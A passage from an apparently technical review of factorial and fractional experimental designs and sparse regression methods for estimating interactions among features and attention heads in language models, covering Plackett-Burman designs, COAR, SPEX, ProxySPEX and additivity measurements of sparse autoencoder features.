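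Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published another family of designs in 1946, in which the number of runs has to be a multiple of four but does not have to be a power of two. Foster gives the recipe for testing 11 factors in 12 runs. The first run uses the settings

+ + − + + + − − − + −

Each of the next ten runs shifts the previous run's signs one place to the right and moves the last sign to the front. The twelfth run has every factor off.

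*Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026) distinguishes two types of Plackett-Burman design. When the number of runs is a power of two, any two effects are either fully separate or completely mixed. In the other type, they can be partly mixed. In the 12-run design, the estimate of each main effect includes plus or minus one third of every interaction between two other features, and with 11 features there are 45 such interactions. No single interaction can appear at full strength as a main effect, but a large one distorts the estimates for all nine features that are not part of it.

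### What sixteen features would cost

Ma and colleagues study sets of 16 features, which have 120 pairs. The table compares the number of masks each approach needs. Each mask has to run on all the prompts.

| Approach | Masks | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time from all off | 17 | Solo effects |
| Plackett–Burman | 20 | Main effects, partly mixed with pairwise interactions |
| Resolution IV fraction | 32 | Main effects; pairwise interactions only in mixtures of eight |
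| One at a time from all off and from all on | 34 | Solo and removal effects |
| Every single feature and every pair | 137 | Solo effects and pairwise interactions, with all other features off |
| Resolution V fraction | 256 | Main effects and all pairwise interactions, if higher orders are negligible |
| Full factorial | 65,536 | Everything |

The resolution V design needs 256 runs because it has to estimate 137 quantities (an average, 16 main effects and 120 pairwise interactions), and 128 runs can estimate at most 128. A suitable set of generators exists for 16 factors in 256 runs.

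Testing every pair directly takes 137 masks, but each interaction is estimated from only four runs, so its standard deviation is 2σ if the noise is independent. The resolution V design takes 256 runs, less than twice as many, and uses all of them to estimate each interaction, which reduces the standard deviation by a factor of eight, to 0.25σ. However, it measures each interaction averaged over backgrounds, while the direct tests measure it with all other features off.

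Running 256 masks is practical for one behaviour in a small open-weight model. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so several hundred features would need tens of thousands of runs. At that scale, researchers usually use random masks and assume that most interactions are zero.

### The assumption of sparsity

A fractional experiment is informative only if the effects it mixes are not all large. Experimenters usually justify this assumption with the sparsity-of-effects principle, that a few main effects and low-order interactions account for most of what happens. Foster lists two related regularities. Under hierarchy, main effects tend to be larger than pairwise interactions, which tend to be larger than three-way ones. Under inheritance, factors with large main effects are more likely to interact. Foster used all three regularities to simulate realistic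 systems, with coefficients estimated from 113 published factorial experiments on three to six factors each.

Redundancy is one of several ways that features of a network could break these regularities. Suppose that eight features feed an OR gate, which gives a score of 1 if at least one of them is on. Each feature then matters in only one of its 128 backgrounds, the one where the other seven are off, so its main effect is 1/128. Every interaction, from the pairs up to the one involving all eight features, has a contrast of the same size. There is therefore no hierarchy, and any fraction mixes the main effects with equally large interactions. The name movers of GPT-2 small behave somewhat like this, since the damage is greatest when whole groups are removed.

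Interactions can also be small but numerous, as those caused by normalisation may be. With 16 features, each feature belongs to 15 pairs, and the small interactions in those pairs can add up to the size of a main effect, especially when the steering is strong. A score with a threshold or a ceiling, such as accuracy, can itself introduce high-order interactions.

The way researchers choose features is another reason for doubt. An engineer testing a factory process picks factors such as temperature and pressure, which affect the process in different ways. Interpretability researchers often pick the features most strongly associated with one behaviour, and these are more likely than other features to serve the same function.

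### Three machine-learning experiments

Published uses of these designs in machine learning mostly concern a system's ingredients rather than its features, but the logic is the same. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model:

- G, a gate on the output of attention
- M, an optimiser called Muon
- S, extra normalisation
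- E, mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks
- H, replacing six of the eight attention layers with a recurrent alternative

Sengupta ran 16 of the 32 combinations, using the generator I = GMSEH, which gives resolution V. The score was the loss on held-out text, so lower is better. Sengupta ran each combination with two seeds. Runs with the same seed used identical batches of training data, so each seed was a block.

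On average, E lowered the loss by 0.098, M (Muon) by 0.051, H (the recurrent layers) by 0.037 and S by 0.019. The gate's main effect was +0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. The largest pairwise contrast, between M and H, was +0.012. If three-way interactions are negligible, Muon lowered the loss by 0.063 without the recurrent layers and by 0.038 with them.

However, the gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when added by itself to the unmodified model, so someone testing one change at a time would have recommended it. Sengupta points out that the design can't show whether to include the gate with the other four changes, because the combination of M, S, E and H without G was not among the 16.

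The gate's solo effect can also be used to test the design's assumption that interactions among three or more changes are zero, because the unmodified model was outside the fraction too. Under that assumption, the solo effect would equal the gate's main effect minus its four pairwise contrasts, which for the first seed is 0.0021 − 0.0014, or about +0.001. The measured effect was −0.019. The gap of 0.02 is about four times its standard error, given Sengupta's estimate that the loss varies by 0.0036 between repeat runs. Higher-order interactions therefore probably matter here, though 16 of them contribute to the gap and each could be small.

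The repeat runs showed another failure of sparsity. With one seed, all 16 runs are needed to estimate the 16 coefficients, so none are left to measure noise. Sengupta first used a standard workaround, which assumes that most effects are zero and treats their typical size as noise. This gave an estimate of 0.020 for the variation between runs, while the repeats gave 0.0036, less than a fifth of that. The first estimate was too high because many of the contrasts assumed to be empty contained real effects. Only E, M and H stood out under that estimate, but S and six of the ten pairwise contrasts also stood out under the second.

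Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller design in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*. They gave a coding agent up to four aids for writing a simulator's input files: document retrieval (R), a check that stops the agent from finishing with invalid files (S), the same check as a tool it can call at any time (X), and a memory of useful conventions (M). They ran eight of the 16 possible combinations three times each, selecting the eight with a generator of the form D = ABC. They rejected one-at-a-time ablation because it would miss a case in which R and S help only together.

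Retrieval lowered the quality score by 0.037 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other three aids changed it by about 0.01 or less. But this design has resolution IV, so the R–S interaction cannot be separated from the X–M interaction. Their joint contrast, calculated from the eight published averages, is −0.010, about as large as the main effects of S, X and M. Its standard error is about 0.009, so it may be noise. Even if it were clearly real, identifying which pair was responsible would require testing some of the other eight combinations.

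A fractional experiment can also go unfinished. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a plan to test 242 configurations of a system that looks up documents before answering, but only 167 ran because of database problems and limits on access to the language model. The design was of a kind optimised by computer for a given set of effects, and the completed runs still allowed estimates of the main effects and 28 pairwise interactions. Dropping runs from any balanced design starts to mix effects that were separate, so a researcher who expects interruptions should run the most important comparisons first.

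### The case for one at a time

Frey reports something similar from industry. A maker of farm equipment had planned large blocks of experiments and left more than half of them unfinished, in some cases because an early run had already found a good enough solution. If the goal is a better setting rather than a full account of the effects, testing one factor at a time has real advantages, especially in an adaptive version:

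1. Measure the score at a starting point.
2. Change one factor. Keep the change if the score improves, and undo it otherwise.
3. Go on to the next factor from the best setting so far, until each has had one turn.

In the three-feature example, the search takes four runs. In the order A, B, C, the gain rises from 0 to 6, 7 and 15, and the search finds the best combination. In the order C, B, A, changing C brings no improvement, so the search drops it and ends with A and B at 7 points. The search reaches 15 points in the three orders that try A before C, and 7 in the other three.

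Frey and colleagues compared this search with fractional designs on 66 sets of results from published full factorial experiments. The table gives the average percentage of the possible improvement each method achieved, with no experimental error and with the highest level they considered.

| Strength of interactions | Adaptive, no error | Fraction, no error | Adaptive, high error | Fraction, high error |
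|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 99 | 69 | 75 |
| Moderate | 96 | 90 | 64 | 70 |
| Strong | 86 | 67 | 56 | 50 |
| Dominant | 80 | 39 | 59 | 35 |

The fractional design did better than the adaptive search only when noise was high and interactions were at most moderate. When interactions are strong, the fractional design's estimates of main effects are badly mixed with the interactions and lead researchers to the wrong setting, whereas the adaptive search adopts only settings it has run. Language models suit the adaptive search in one respect, because researchers can keep noise low by using many prompts.

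These results are about finding a good combination and don't apply to dividing the credit for it. The order A, B, C credits the features with 6, 1 and 8 points, and the order A, C, B credits them with 6, 4 and 5. Both sets sum to 15, but B's share depends on its position in the order.

Frey and Hungjen Wang also derived how often the first one-at-a-time test gets the direction of a main effect right. Their model has n factors, random main effects and pairwise interactions, and no higher orders. In −1/+1 coding, let m be the standard deviation of the main-effect coefficients, q that of the interaction coefficients, and e that of the noise. The probability is

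½ + (1/π) · arcsin( m / √(m² + (n − 1)q² + e²/2) )

Suppose there is no noise and a typical interaction is a quarter the size of a typical main effect. With three factors, the test gets the direction right 89% of the time. With 16 factors, this falls to 76% because 15 interactions influence the result. Even modest interactions can therefore make a solo effect a poor guide to how a feature behaves in other backgrounds.

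Foster accepts the standard objections to one-at-a-time testing, including that it needs more runs for the same precision, misses some interactions and may not find the best setting. Foster defends it for cases where experimenters lack the resources to plan a larger experiment, need some improvement at once, or don't yet know a sensible range for each factor. The last case is common in steering. Before running any factorial experiment, a researcher has to find a strength at which each feature has an effect without making the text incoherent, and single-feature sweeps are a natural way to find it.

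### What happens when the interactions are left out

A factorial experiment does not help if the analysis ignores the interactions. Economists have often left them out when analysing randomised trials that test several policies at once. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined 27 factorial experiments that leading economics journals published between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen of them used a "short" model without interactions. When Muralidharan and colleagues put the interactions back in, more than half of those papers' results lost statistical significance.

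This is partly because, in a balanced trial, the short model estimates main effects, while the full model with 0/1 coding estimates solo effects. A government choosing one policy to add to existing services usually needs the solo effect. In the three-feature example, the short model's estimate for C is 3.25 points, but steering C alone would produce no gain.

A real effect can easily lose significance when the interaction terms are added back, because solo effects are harder to measure than main effects. In an eight-run design, the estimate of a solo effect has twice the standard deviation of the estimate of a main effect.

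In the same eight runs, the average change in one feature's effect when another is switched on has twice the standard deviation of a main effect. If that change is as large as a main effect that only just reaches significance, it will usually fail a significance test. A researcher who tests the interactions first and drops those that fail will then report the main effect as though it applied in every background.

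## Estimating interactions among many features

A resolution V design can separate all 120 pairs among 16 features with 256 masks. But 10,000 features have about 50 million pairs, and even the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 dictionaries has more features than that. Nobody can test so many pairs, so researchers assume that most interactions are close to zero and search for the exceptions. Most of their methods follow the same recipe:

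1. Draw masks at random and measure the score under each one.
2. Fit a model that predicts the score from the mask, using few terms.
3. Use the model to predict the scores of other masks, kept aside during the fitting, and compare the predictions with the real scores.

The last step usually gives a held-out R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average. A model with enough terms can match any set of scores it was fitted to, so its fit to those scores is weak evidence.

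### Adding up single effects

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry's method, COAR, uses the simplest kind of model, in which every component has a fixed effect (*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, 2024). They divided GPT-2 into 64,512 components, each a single vector of weights, and measured how well it predicted the words of 1,000 short stories. For each story, they fitted a linear regression to the results of 200,000 masks, each of which removed a random 2.5% of the components.

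On new masks of the same size, the predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.85. For Phi-2, a larger model answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, the correlation was 0.66, so the additive predictions accounted for about 44% of the variation. Interactions may not explain all of the rest, because Shah and colleagues estimated 55,552 effects from 100,000 masks, and errors in those estimates also lower the correlation.

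They also compared COAR with one-at-a-time testing on an image classifier with 22,720 components. When they removed a random 5% of the components, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual scores, compared with 0.34 for the sum of the components' separate removal effects. Each separate effect is measured by removing one component from the intact model, whereas COAR estimates a component's average effect when about a thousand others are already missing, as they were in the test.

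COAR needs more masks than there are components. If only k of N components matter, far fewer masks can be enough, with the number growing roughly as k·log(N/k). Erramilli found such a case in the small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where four of the 32 coordinates accounted for 98.4% of the total squared effect. There, 12 masks gave a held-out R² of 0.935, while a method that did not assume sparsity needed 32 masks to do as well.

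*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. It used the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to exactly zero. The table compares the Lasso with two slower searches. The stepwise search removes the head whose loss does the most damage, retests the remaining heads with that one gone, and repeats this until it has chosen five. The single-pass search tests each head once in the intact model and takes the top five. The figures are the percentage points lost when the five chosen heads are removed together, with the number of masks in brackets.

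| Task | Stepwise search | Single-pass search | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.4 (5,120) | 47.9 (1,024) | 48.4 (100) |
| Writing code | 20.0 (5,120) | 17.0 (1,024) | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.9 (1,024) | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 (5,120) | 43.4 (1,024) | 34.5 (100) |

The Lasso did about as well as the single-pass search on mathematics and code with a fraction of the runs, and much better on swearing. Bair and colleagues assume that the effects of the important heads roughly add up, and treat interactions as noise. Yet their results suggest that interactions matter. If effects were additive and the measurements exact, the stepwise and single-pass searches would pick the same five heads. But the stepwise search did more damage on all four tasks, including 28 points more on swearing, probably because it tests each head with the previously chosen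 heads already removed. Noise may explain part of the gap, since the searches used small samples of prompts.

### Searching for interactions of any order

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) include interactions in the model. They mostly study the words of a text instead of a model's internal features, but the mathematics is the same. A mask hides some of the words, and the score might be the logit for a positive film review. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", a method that only adds up single effects credits "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive, while SPEX finds the interaction between them.

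SPEX describes the score by its Fourier transform. For a set of features T, the Fourier coefficient is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S)

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over all masks S, and |S∩T| is the number of features in T that are on. For A and B in the three-feature example, this gives

F(AB) = (0 − 6 − 6 + 0 + 7 − 11 − 6 + 15)/8 = −0.875

This is the coefficient of AB in the previous section's −1/+1 regression. The Fourier and regression coefficients for a set T are always equal, except that the sign is reversed when T has an odd number of features. The Fourier transform is therefore equivalent to the standard factorial analysis, and A's main effect is −2F(A) = 6.75. The same coefficients can be converted into other measures of credit, including Shapley values.

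With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, so SPEX relies on nearly all of them being close to zero. It also relies on aliasing, which fractional designs try to keep harmless:

1. It chooses a group of masks that sorts all the coefficients into 256 mixtures. If few coefficients are large, many mixtures contain only one large coefficient.
2. It runs the group again with certain features switched to the opposite setting in every mask. Switching a feature reverses the sign of every coefficient that involves it and leaves the others unchanged. In a mixture with one large coefficient, the pattern of sign changes therefore identifies the features involved.
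3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other mixtures they belong to, which may leave a single large coefficient in some of those, and repeats the search.

SPEX chooses which features to switch using an error-correcting code, of the kind used to send data over a noisy line, so it can tolerate some noise. It can handle about 1,000 features, while methods that list every possible interaction become impractical at around 20. On long texts, its predictions were up to 20% more accurate than those of additive methods. In one set of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary to answer a question.

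However, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five features among 100. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold by using the fact that large interactions usually come with their lower-order subsets, as in the three-feature example, where the largest interaction, between A and C, comes with main effects of both. To measure how often this happens, they took the largest coefficients for a text and checked, for each one, what share of the sets made by leaving out one feature were also on the list. The average was above 80% for both film reviews and captioned images. This pattern is a weaker condition than the hierarchy that experimenters usually assume, because the lower-order effects only have to be large, not larger than the interaction.

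ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores of random masks. The fitted model consists of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before. A tree splits the masks by whether one feature is on, then splits each group by another feature, so a path through A and then C can represent their interaction. The fitting algorithm selects each split by how much it improves the predictions, which makes the A–C interaction easy to find if A already matters on average.

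The method then converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients. Where a tree splits on a feature, the average of the two branches gives the terms without that feature, and half their difference gives the terms with it. About 200 coefficients kept nearly all of the accuracy. The trees did poorly in simulations with large five-feature interactions and no lower-order effects.

#### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B

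Butler and colleagues also tested ProxySPEX on internal components, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They studied 96 attention heads at a time, from three neighbouring layers near the start, middle or end of the model. For each group, they drew 5,000 random masks that removed half the heads on average, and measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They then used ProxySPEX's fitted model to choose which heads to keep.

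At every size tested, models pruned this way were more accurate on the remaining 111 questions than models pruned with the Lasso. The interactions therefore contained information that the single effects lacked. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, also accounted for more of the variation in later layers.

Part of the interaction within layers may come from how the experiment was done. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the output of the remaining heads in the layer, doubling it if half were gone. Removing one head therefore strengthens all the others in its layer, which can create interactions even if the heads work independently. But the scaling rule was the same in every layer, so it doesn't obviously explain why the interaction increases in later layers.

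Bair and colleagues argue that they don't need to model interactions for their purpose. Using 300 masks over the whole model, the Lasso chose five heads whose masking lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.1 points. Using 500 masks over 96 heads, ProxySPEX chose five whose masking lowered it by 41.9 points. Five hundred masks is a small budget for ProxySPEX, but the comparison suggests that an additive model is often good enough to find a few important heads.

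Dividing the damage among those heads is harder. Two of them, L16H21 and L15H13, together account for a loss of 35 points. Earlier research found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. Since the model needs both numbers to compute the sum, the two heads may well interact strongly, and a ranking of the heads would not show it.

### A column for every pair

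Another approach is to add the interactions to the regression explicitly. In an additive regression, each feature has a column that records its setting aᵢ in every run. Erramilli adds a column for each product aᵢaⱼ:

score = constant + Σ xᵢaᵢ + Σ gᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + error

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The coefficient gᵢⱼ measures the interaction between features i and j. The equation is still linear in the unknown coefficients, so the usual methods of sparse regression apply.

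To test whether this works, Erramilli built an artificial system with known answers. Its 64 components gave 2,080 possible terms, made up of 64 single effects and 2,016 pairwise interactions. Only four were real: two single effects, one interaction between components that had no effect separately, and one interaction that imitated redundancy.

The fitting method was orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the column that best matches the scores and fits its coefficient, then repeatedly adds the column that best matches what is left over and refits all the chosen coefficients together. With 256 nearly noiseless masks, it recovered the real pairs and predicted new masks almost perfectly. None of the methods without product columns reached a held-out R² of 0.5 at the larger of two intervention sizes. These methods included gradients, gradients corrected by one or several gains, single-component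 tests and additive sparse regression.

Erramilli then reduced the number of masks, requiring a held-out R² of at least 0.95 and recovery of at least 99% of the real pairs. Regression with product columns first met both conditions with 64 masks at size 5 and 72 at size 8. Testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016 runs. The k·log(N/k) rule gives about 25 masks for four terms among 2,080, so the regression required nearly three times as many as the rule suggests.

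If the same factor applied to 100 real terms among 10,000 features and their pairs, a few thousand masks would be enough. The regression would still have to search 50 million columns, which SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid by never listing the pairs.

#### Why more data cannot replace a missing term

Suppose the score is a₁a₂, the product of two features' settings, each of which is either −1 or +1. If all four combinations are equally common, neither feature has an effect on average, so the best additive model predicts zero for every combination, and more runs would not improve it.

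More data makes the estimated coefficients more precise, but an additive model still cannot represent an interaction. In the three-feature example, interactions account for 17% of the variance, so no additive model can exceed an R² of 0.83 over the eight masks, however often the researcher repeats them.

#### Finding a pair and predicting its effect

A search can find the right pair without measuring its effect accurately, because the pair's column only has to match the scores better than the false columns do. Predicting the score for a new mask requires good estimates of every important coefficient.

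A report that two features interact can be right even when its estimate of how much they interact is too poor to use. Erramilli showed this by adding random noise to the scores from 96 masks. At size 5, the method found the interacting pairs and predicted the scores of new masks well until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.01. It still found the pairs up to 0.05, but by then its predictions were unreliable. At size 8, the corresponding limits were 0.05 and 0.2.

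#### How held-out masks expose false pairs

If two features are always switched on and off together, with on coded as 1 and off as 0, then a₁, a₂ and a₁a₂ are identical columns, and their effects are completely aliased. New masks that switch on each feature without the other would separate the effects.

Random masks rarely produce identical columns, but near matches are likely when there are many columns. For 72 balanced random masks, the correlation between two unrelated columns has a standard deviation of about 0.12. Among 2,080 columns, the one most similar to a real term typically has a correlation of about 0.4 with it. A false pair can therefore look plausible on the masks used for fitting, but its match to the real term is accidental and unlikely to recur with new random masks.

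Erramilli tested an extreme case in which a component with no effect had the same setting as a real one in every fitting mask. Checking the candidates on independent masks eliminated the false one. The test did not include the harder case of a false pair that resembles a real pair.

#### Using gradients

A researcher who can calculate gradients can look for interactions with less compute. A Hessian-vector product measures how the gradient changes as the activation moves in a chosen direction, without calculating the whole matrix H. For direction dⱼ, the result is Hdⱼ, and its dot product with another direction dᵢ, written dᵢᵀHdⱼ, estimates the interaction between features i and j. One Hessian-vector product is therefore enough to estimate feature j's interactions with all the other features. On a given prompt, 10,000 Hessian-vector products would cover all 50 million pairs, and if few pairs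 interact, using mixtures of directions can reduce the number further.

In the artificial system, Erramilli needed only 12 Hessian-vector products at size 5 and 24 at size 8, plus one gradient for the single effects. Without the single effects, the method still identified the right pairs, but its R² was only 0.36 at size 5 and 0.60 at size 8.

These results are a best case, because the artificial score was exactly quadratic and so had the same curvature everywhere. In a language model, the curvature at the starting point may not describe a large intervention. To check for this problem in single components, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term ½δᵀHδ by the size of the gradient's estimate. A high ratio means that the gradient alone is unreliable. Gradients also require a smooth score, such as a logit difference. They cannot be used directly on accuracy or on a judge's ratings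 of generated text, which leaves masks as the only option for those scores.

### A case where pairs add nothing

Erramilli also tested product columns on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and found no benefit. The interventions used eight directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, one in each of eight layers from 5 to 26. The score compared the log-probabilities of four ways to begin a refusal with those of four ways to begin a helpful answer.

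The experiment had 401 combinations of the directions. Erramilli fitted the models at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, then tested them at 0.75 on 128 new combinations and 224 new prompts.

| Model | Coefficients | Held-out R² | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, adjusted for strength | 20 | 0.9829 | 0.003790 |
| With all 28 pairs | 48 | 0.9835 | 0.003801 |

Adding the pairs increased the average error by 0.29%, with a 95% interval from a 3.56% increase to a 5.65% reduction. Erramilli had decided beforehand that a 5% reduction would matter in practice. The test therefore gives no reason to include the pairs, but it does not quite rule out a useful improvement.

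The interventions also seem to have been weak. The published errors and R² imply that the score had a standard deviation of only about 0.036 across the test. If the score is measured in log-probability, a typical intervention changed the odds of a refusal by about 4%. Weak interventions are generally closer to additive, so the same directions could still interact when steered hard enough to turn refusals into answers.

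### When to stop adding terms

The artificial system needed pair terms and the Qwen experiment did not, although nobody could have known this from the number of features or the size of the model. Erramilli proposes letting the held-out error decide. In practice, the rule could work like this:

1. Choose the score, the strengths and the kinds of mask that matter for the question. Decide how much error is acceptable, which cannot be less than the noise in the measurements.
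2. Fit an additive model. If it comes from gradients, use a few real interventions to correct its overall scale.
3. Test it on held-out masks, and stop if the error is acceptable.
4. Otherwise, fit the same model to more masks. If the held-out error keeps falling, the coefficients were imprecise. If it levels off too high, the model lacks a term.
5. Add pair terms, and keep those that reliably reduce the error on held-out masks.
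6. If the error is still too high, try higher-order interactions, a different set of features or a different scale for the score.

The name movers in GPT-2 small illustrate the fifth step. Adding the interaction between primary and negative heads greatly improved the additive model's predictions. Adding only the interaction between backup and negative heads raised the explained variation from 75.2% to just 75.4%, and made the predictions worse in 46 of 200 splits of the masks into fitting and test sets. By this rule, the model should include the primary–negative interaction and leave out the backup–negative one. With the interactions between all three pairs of groups, the model explained 90.7% of the variation, so a researcher who needed more accuracy would need more than these terms.

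For SAE features, Ma and colleagues likewise check how much variation remains unexplained after the model includes pairwise interactions. Researchers can stop at an additive model if it predicts well enough for the chosen masks and strengths, but this does not prove that the features never interact.

### Dense interactions and the wrong masks

All the sparse methods can fail when many interactions matter. If all 2,016 pairs in the artificial system had interacted, no method could have recovered their coefficients from 72 masks. Most of SPEX's mixtures would contain several large coefficients, so the sign changes would no longer identify any of them. A sparse regression would still produce a short list of pairs, but chance would largely determine which ones, and the held-out R² would be low.

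A single component can make interactions dense. Bair and colleagues found that removing head L1H29 from Llama-3.1-8B lowered average accuracy on two mathematics tests by 81.3 points, and removing L1H31 lowered it by 81.2. Accuracy cannot fall by 162.5 points when both are removed, so their effects are not additive. Removing either head leaves little accuracy for other heads to affect, so every head that matters for mathematics interacts with both. Bair and colleagues leave such heads out of their final lists, but a random mask that removes one is still nearly useless for studying the rest. Keeping these heads switched on in every mask would avoid this problem.

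A model can also predict its test masks well but fail on the intervention a researcher cares about. Shah and colleagues fitted COAR once with 5% of the components removed and once with 10%. The first version predicted small removals better, and the second predicted large ones better. The gap between the fitted masks and the intervention of interest can be much larger. When Butler and colleagues removed each of 96 heads with probability one half, nearly every mask removed between 33 and 63 of them, so the masks provided almost no direct evidence about removing one head from the intact model.

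Redundancy makes this problem worse. In the earlier example, where eight features feed an OR gate, only one of the 256 masks gives a score of 0, and a random sample of 200 masks has a 46% chance of missing it. A model fitted to such a sample would predict a score of 1 every time, pass a test on most other random samples, and imply that the features have no effect. To guard against this, researchers can supplement the random masks with deliberately chosen ones, such as masks that remove whole groups of features with similar functions.

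## How strongly sparse autoencoder features interact

Ma and colleagues used random masks to measure how far the effects of SAE features depart from additivity in three language models. When they removed features that were already active on a prompt, the joint effects were close to the sum of their separate effects. When they steered with 16 published features at once, most of the variation in the score came from interactions.

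### Removing active features

In the removal experiment, Ma and colleagues analyse each prompt separately. They take the 16 most active features at one layer and one token position, and draw 384 random masks that each keep any given feature with probability one half. They record the score under each mask and fit two models to the scores from 256 masks. One model has only single-feature effects (17 coefficients with the constant), and the other adds all 120 pairs (137 coefficients). They test both models' predictions on the remaining 128 masks.

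Ma and colleagues' main measure is the additivity residual, the share of the score's variance across masks that the best model that adds up single-feature effects leaves unexplained. They prove that when every mask is equally likely, this equals the interactions' share of the variance in a factorial experiment. In the three-feature example, the residual is 17%. Adding the three pairwise interactions to the model lowers it to 0.6%, which is due to the three-feature interaction.

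The table gives the median residual, in per cent, over 1,000 prompts. Each score is a logit or a difference between logits. The layers are about two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
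| Recalling a fact | 5.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Indirect object identification | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Greater-than comparison | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

On a typical prompt, single-feature effects explained 92–98% of the variance. They also put the test masks in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual scores. Adding pairwise effects raised it to 0.996. Individual prompts can be much less additive, and on one pronoun prompt in Llama the residual was 17%.

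The additive model did less well at predicting whether removing a set of features would raise or lower the score relative to the unaltered model, which is closer to what ablation studies test. Averaged over the 18 settings, its prediction was wrong for 9% of the test masks, compared with 5% for the model with pairs. One likely reason is that the fitted effects are averages over masks that keep about eight features, while the unaltered model has all 16.

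When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen three-feature interactions, the predictions were worse than with pairs in all 18 settings, so the improvement from pairs did not come only from having more coefficients.

#### How much is fitting error

A residual measured on test masks is somewhat too high, because it includes errors in the fitted coefficients. For p coefficients and n fitting masks, a standard approximation from regression theory is

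measured residual ≈ true residual × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

With 256 masks, the factor is 1.07 for single effects and 2.16 for pairs. The figures in the table are therefore nearly right, but the residual after adding pairs is less than half the estimate from the test masks.

When Ma and colleagues increased the number of fitting masks from 192 to 256, the measured residual with pairs included fell from 1.5% to 0.9%, almost exactly as the approximation predicts. If the approximation holds, the true residual is about 0.4%. With only 160 masks, adding pairs improved the ranking in nine of the 18 settings, so a small experiment can easily miss real interactions.

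#### Coordinates and depth

To see whether the choice of SAE features matters, Ma and colleagues compared them with random rotations. A rotation replaces the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same space and add up to the same total, so a rotation changes only the runs with some of the 16 on and others off.

The learned features had a lower median residual than the rotations in all 18 settings. The gap was large for subject–verb agreement in Mistral (2.2% against 12.0%) and negligible for greater-than comparisons in the same model (6.5% against 6.6%).

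This does not establish that the features correspond to units of the model's own computation, because their advantage over rotations could be partly geometric. Suppose the score depends on the squared length of the activation, as it might through normalisation. Perpendicular contributions then have exactly additive effects. But if they differ in length, most rotations turn them into mixtures that are not perpendicular, and those mixtures interact.

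In many cases, the residual depended more on layer depth than on the choice of coordinates. The table gives the median residual, in per cent, at the earliest and latest layers tested.

| Model | Layers | Copying a name | Recalling a fact | Indirect object identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 9 → 29 | 11.2 → 1.2 | 17.2 → 7.6 | 22.6 → 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 → 24 | 17.7 → 2.0 | 26.6 → 5.5 | 12.7 → 1.5 |
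| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 → 27 | 20.0 → 25.6 | 28.2 → 9.2 | 21.5 → 17.7 |

The residual fell in eight of the nine comparisons. It also fell in eight of nine for the random rotations, so part of the reason must be that fewer layers remain to make the response nonlinear. The trend is not steady, though. For copying in Llama, the residual was 4.5% at layer 21 and 25.6% at layer 27. Active features are therefore nearly additive at some layers but not others, and interactions are likely to be stronger when a study intervenes early in a model.

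### Steering with sixteen features

For the steering experiment, Ma and colleagues used 16 features that CorrSteer had selected in Llama-3.1 8B because they correlate with correct answers. Each feature acts at a different layer, from 12 to 30, at its published strength. The score is accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Ma and colleagues ran 1,024 of the 65,536 possible masks, half for fitting and half for testing.

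| | Single effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Measured residual | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation with actual accuracy | 0.587 | 0.779 |

Fitting error accounts for little of the first residual. With 512 fitting masks, the approximation above gives estimated true residuals of about 0.62 with single effects alone and 0.28 when pairs are included. Single effects therefore explain less than half of the variation in accuracy, and interactions among three or more features probably account for over a quarter of it.

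The exact figures are uncertain. A smaller run with 16 features and 256 fitting masks gave a first residual of 0.78. The residual also depended on how many features Ma and colleagues included. It was 0.26 with six features, 0.50 with eight, and between 0.58 and 0.81 with ten or more. For active features in Gemma-3 1B, going from six to 20 features raised the residual only from 2.1% to 3.2% for copying and from 4.6% to 8.7% for greater-than comparisons.

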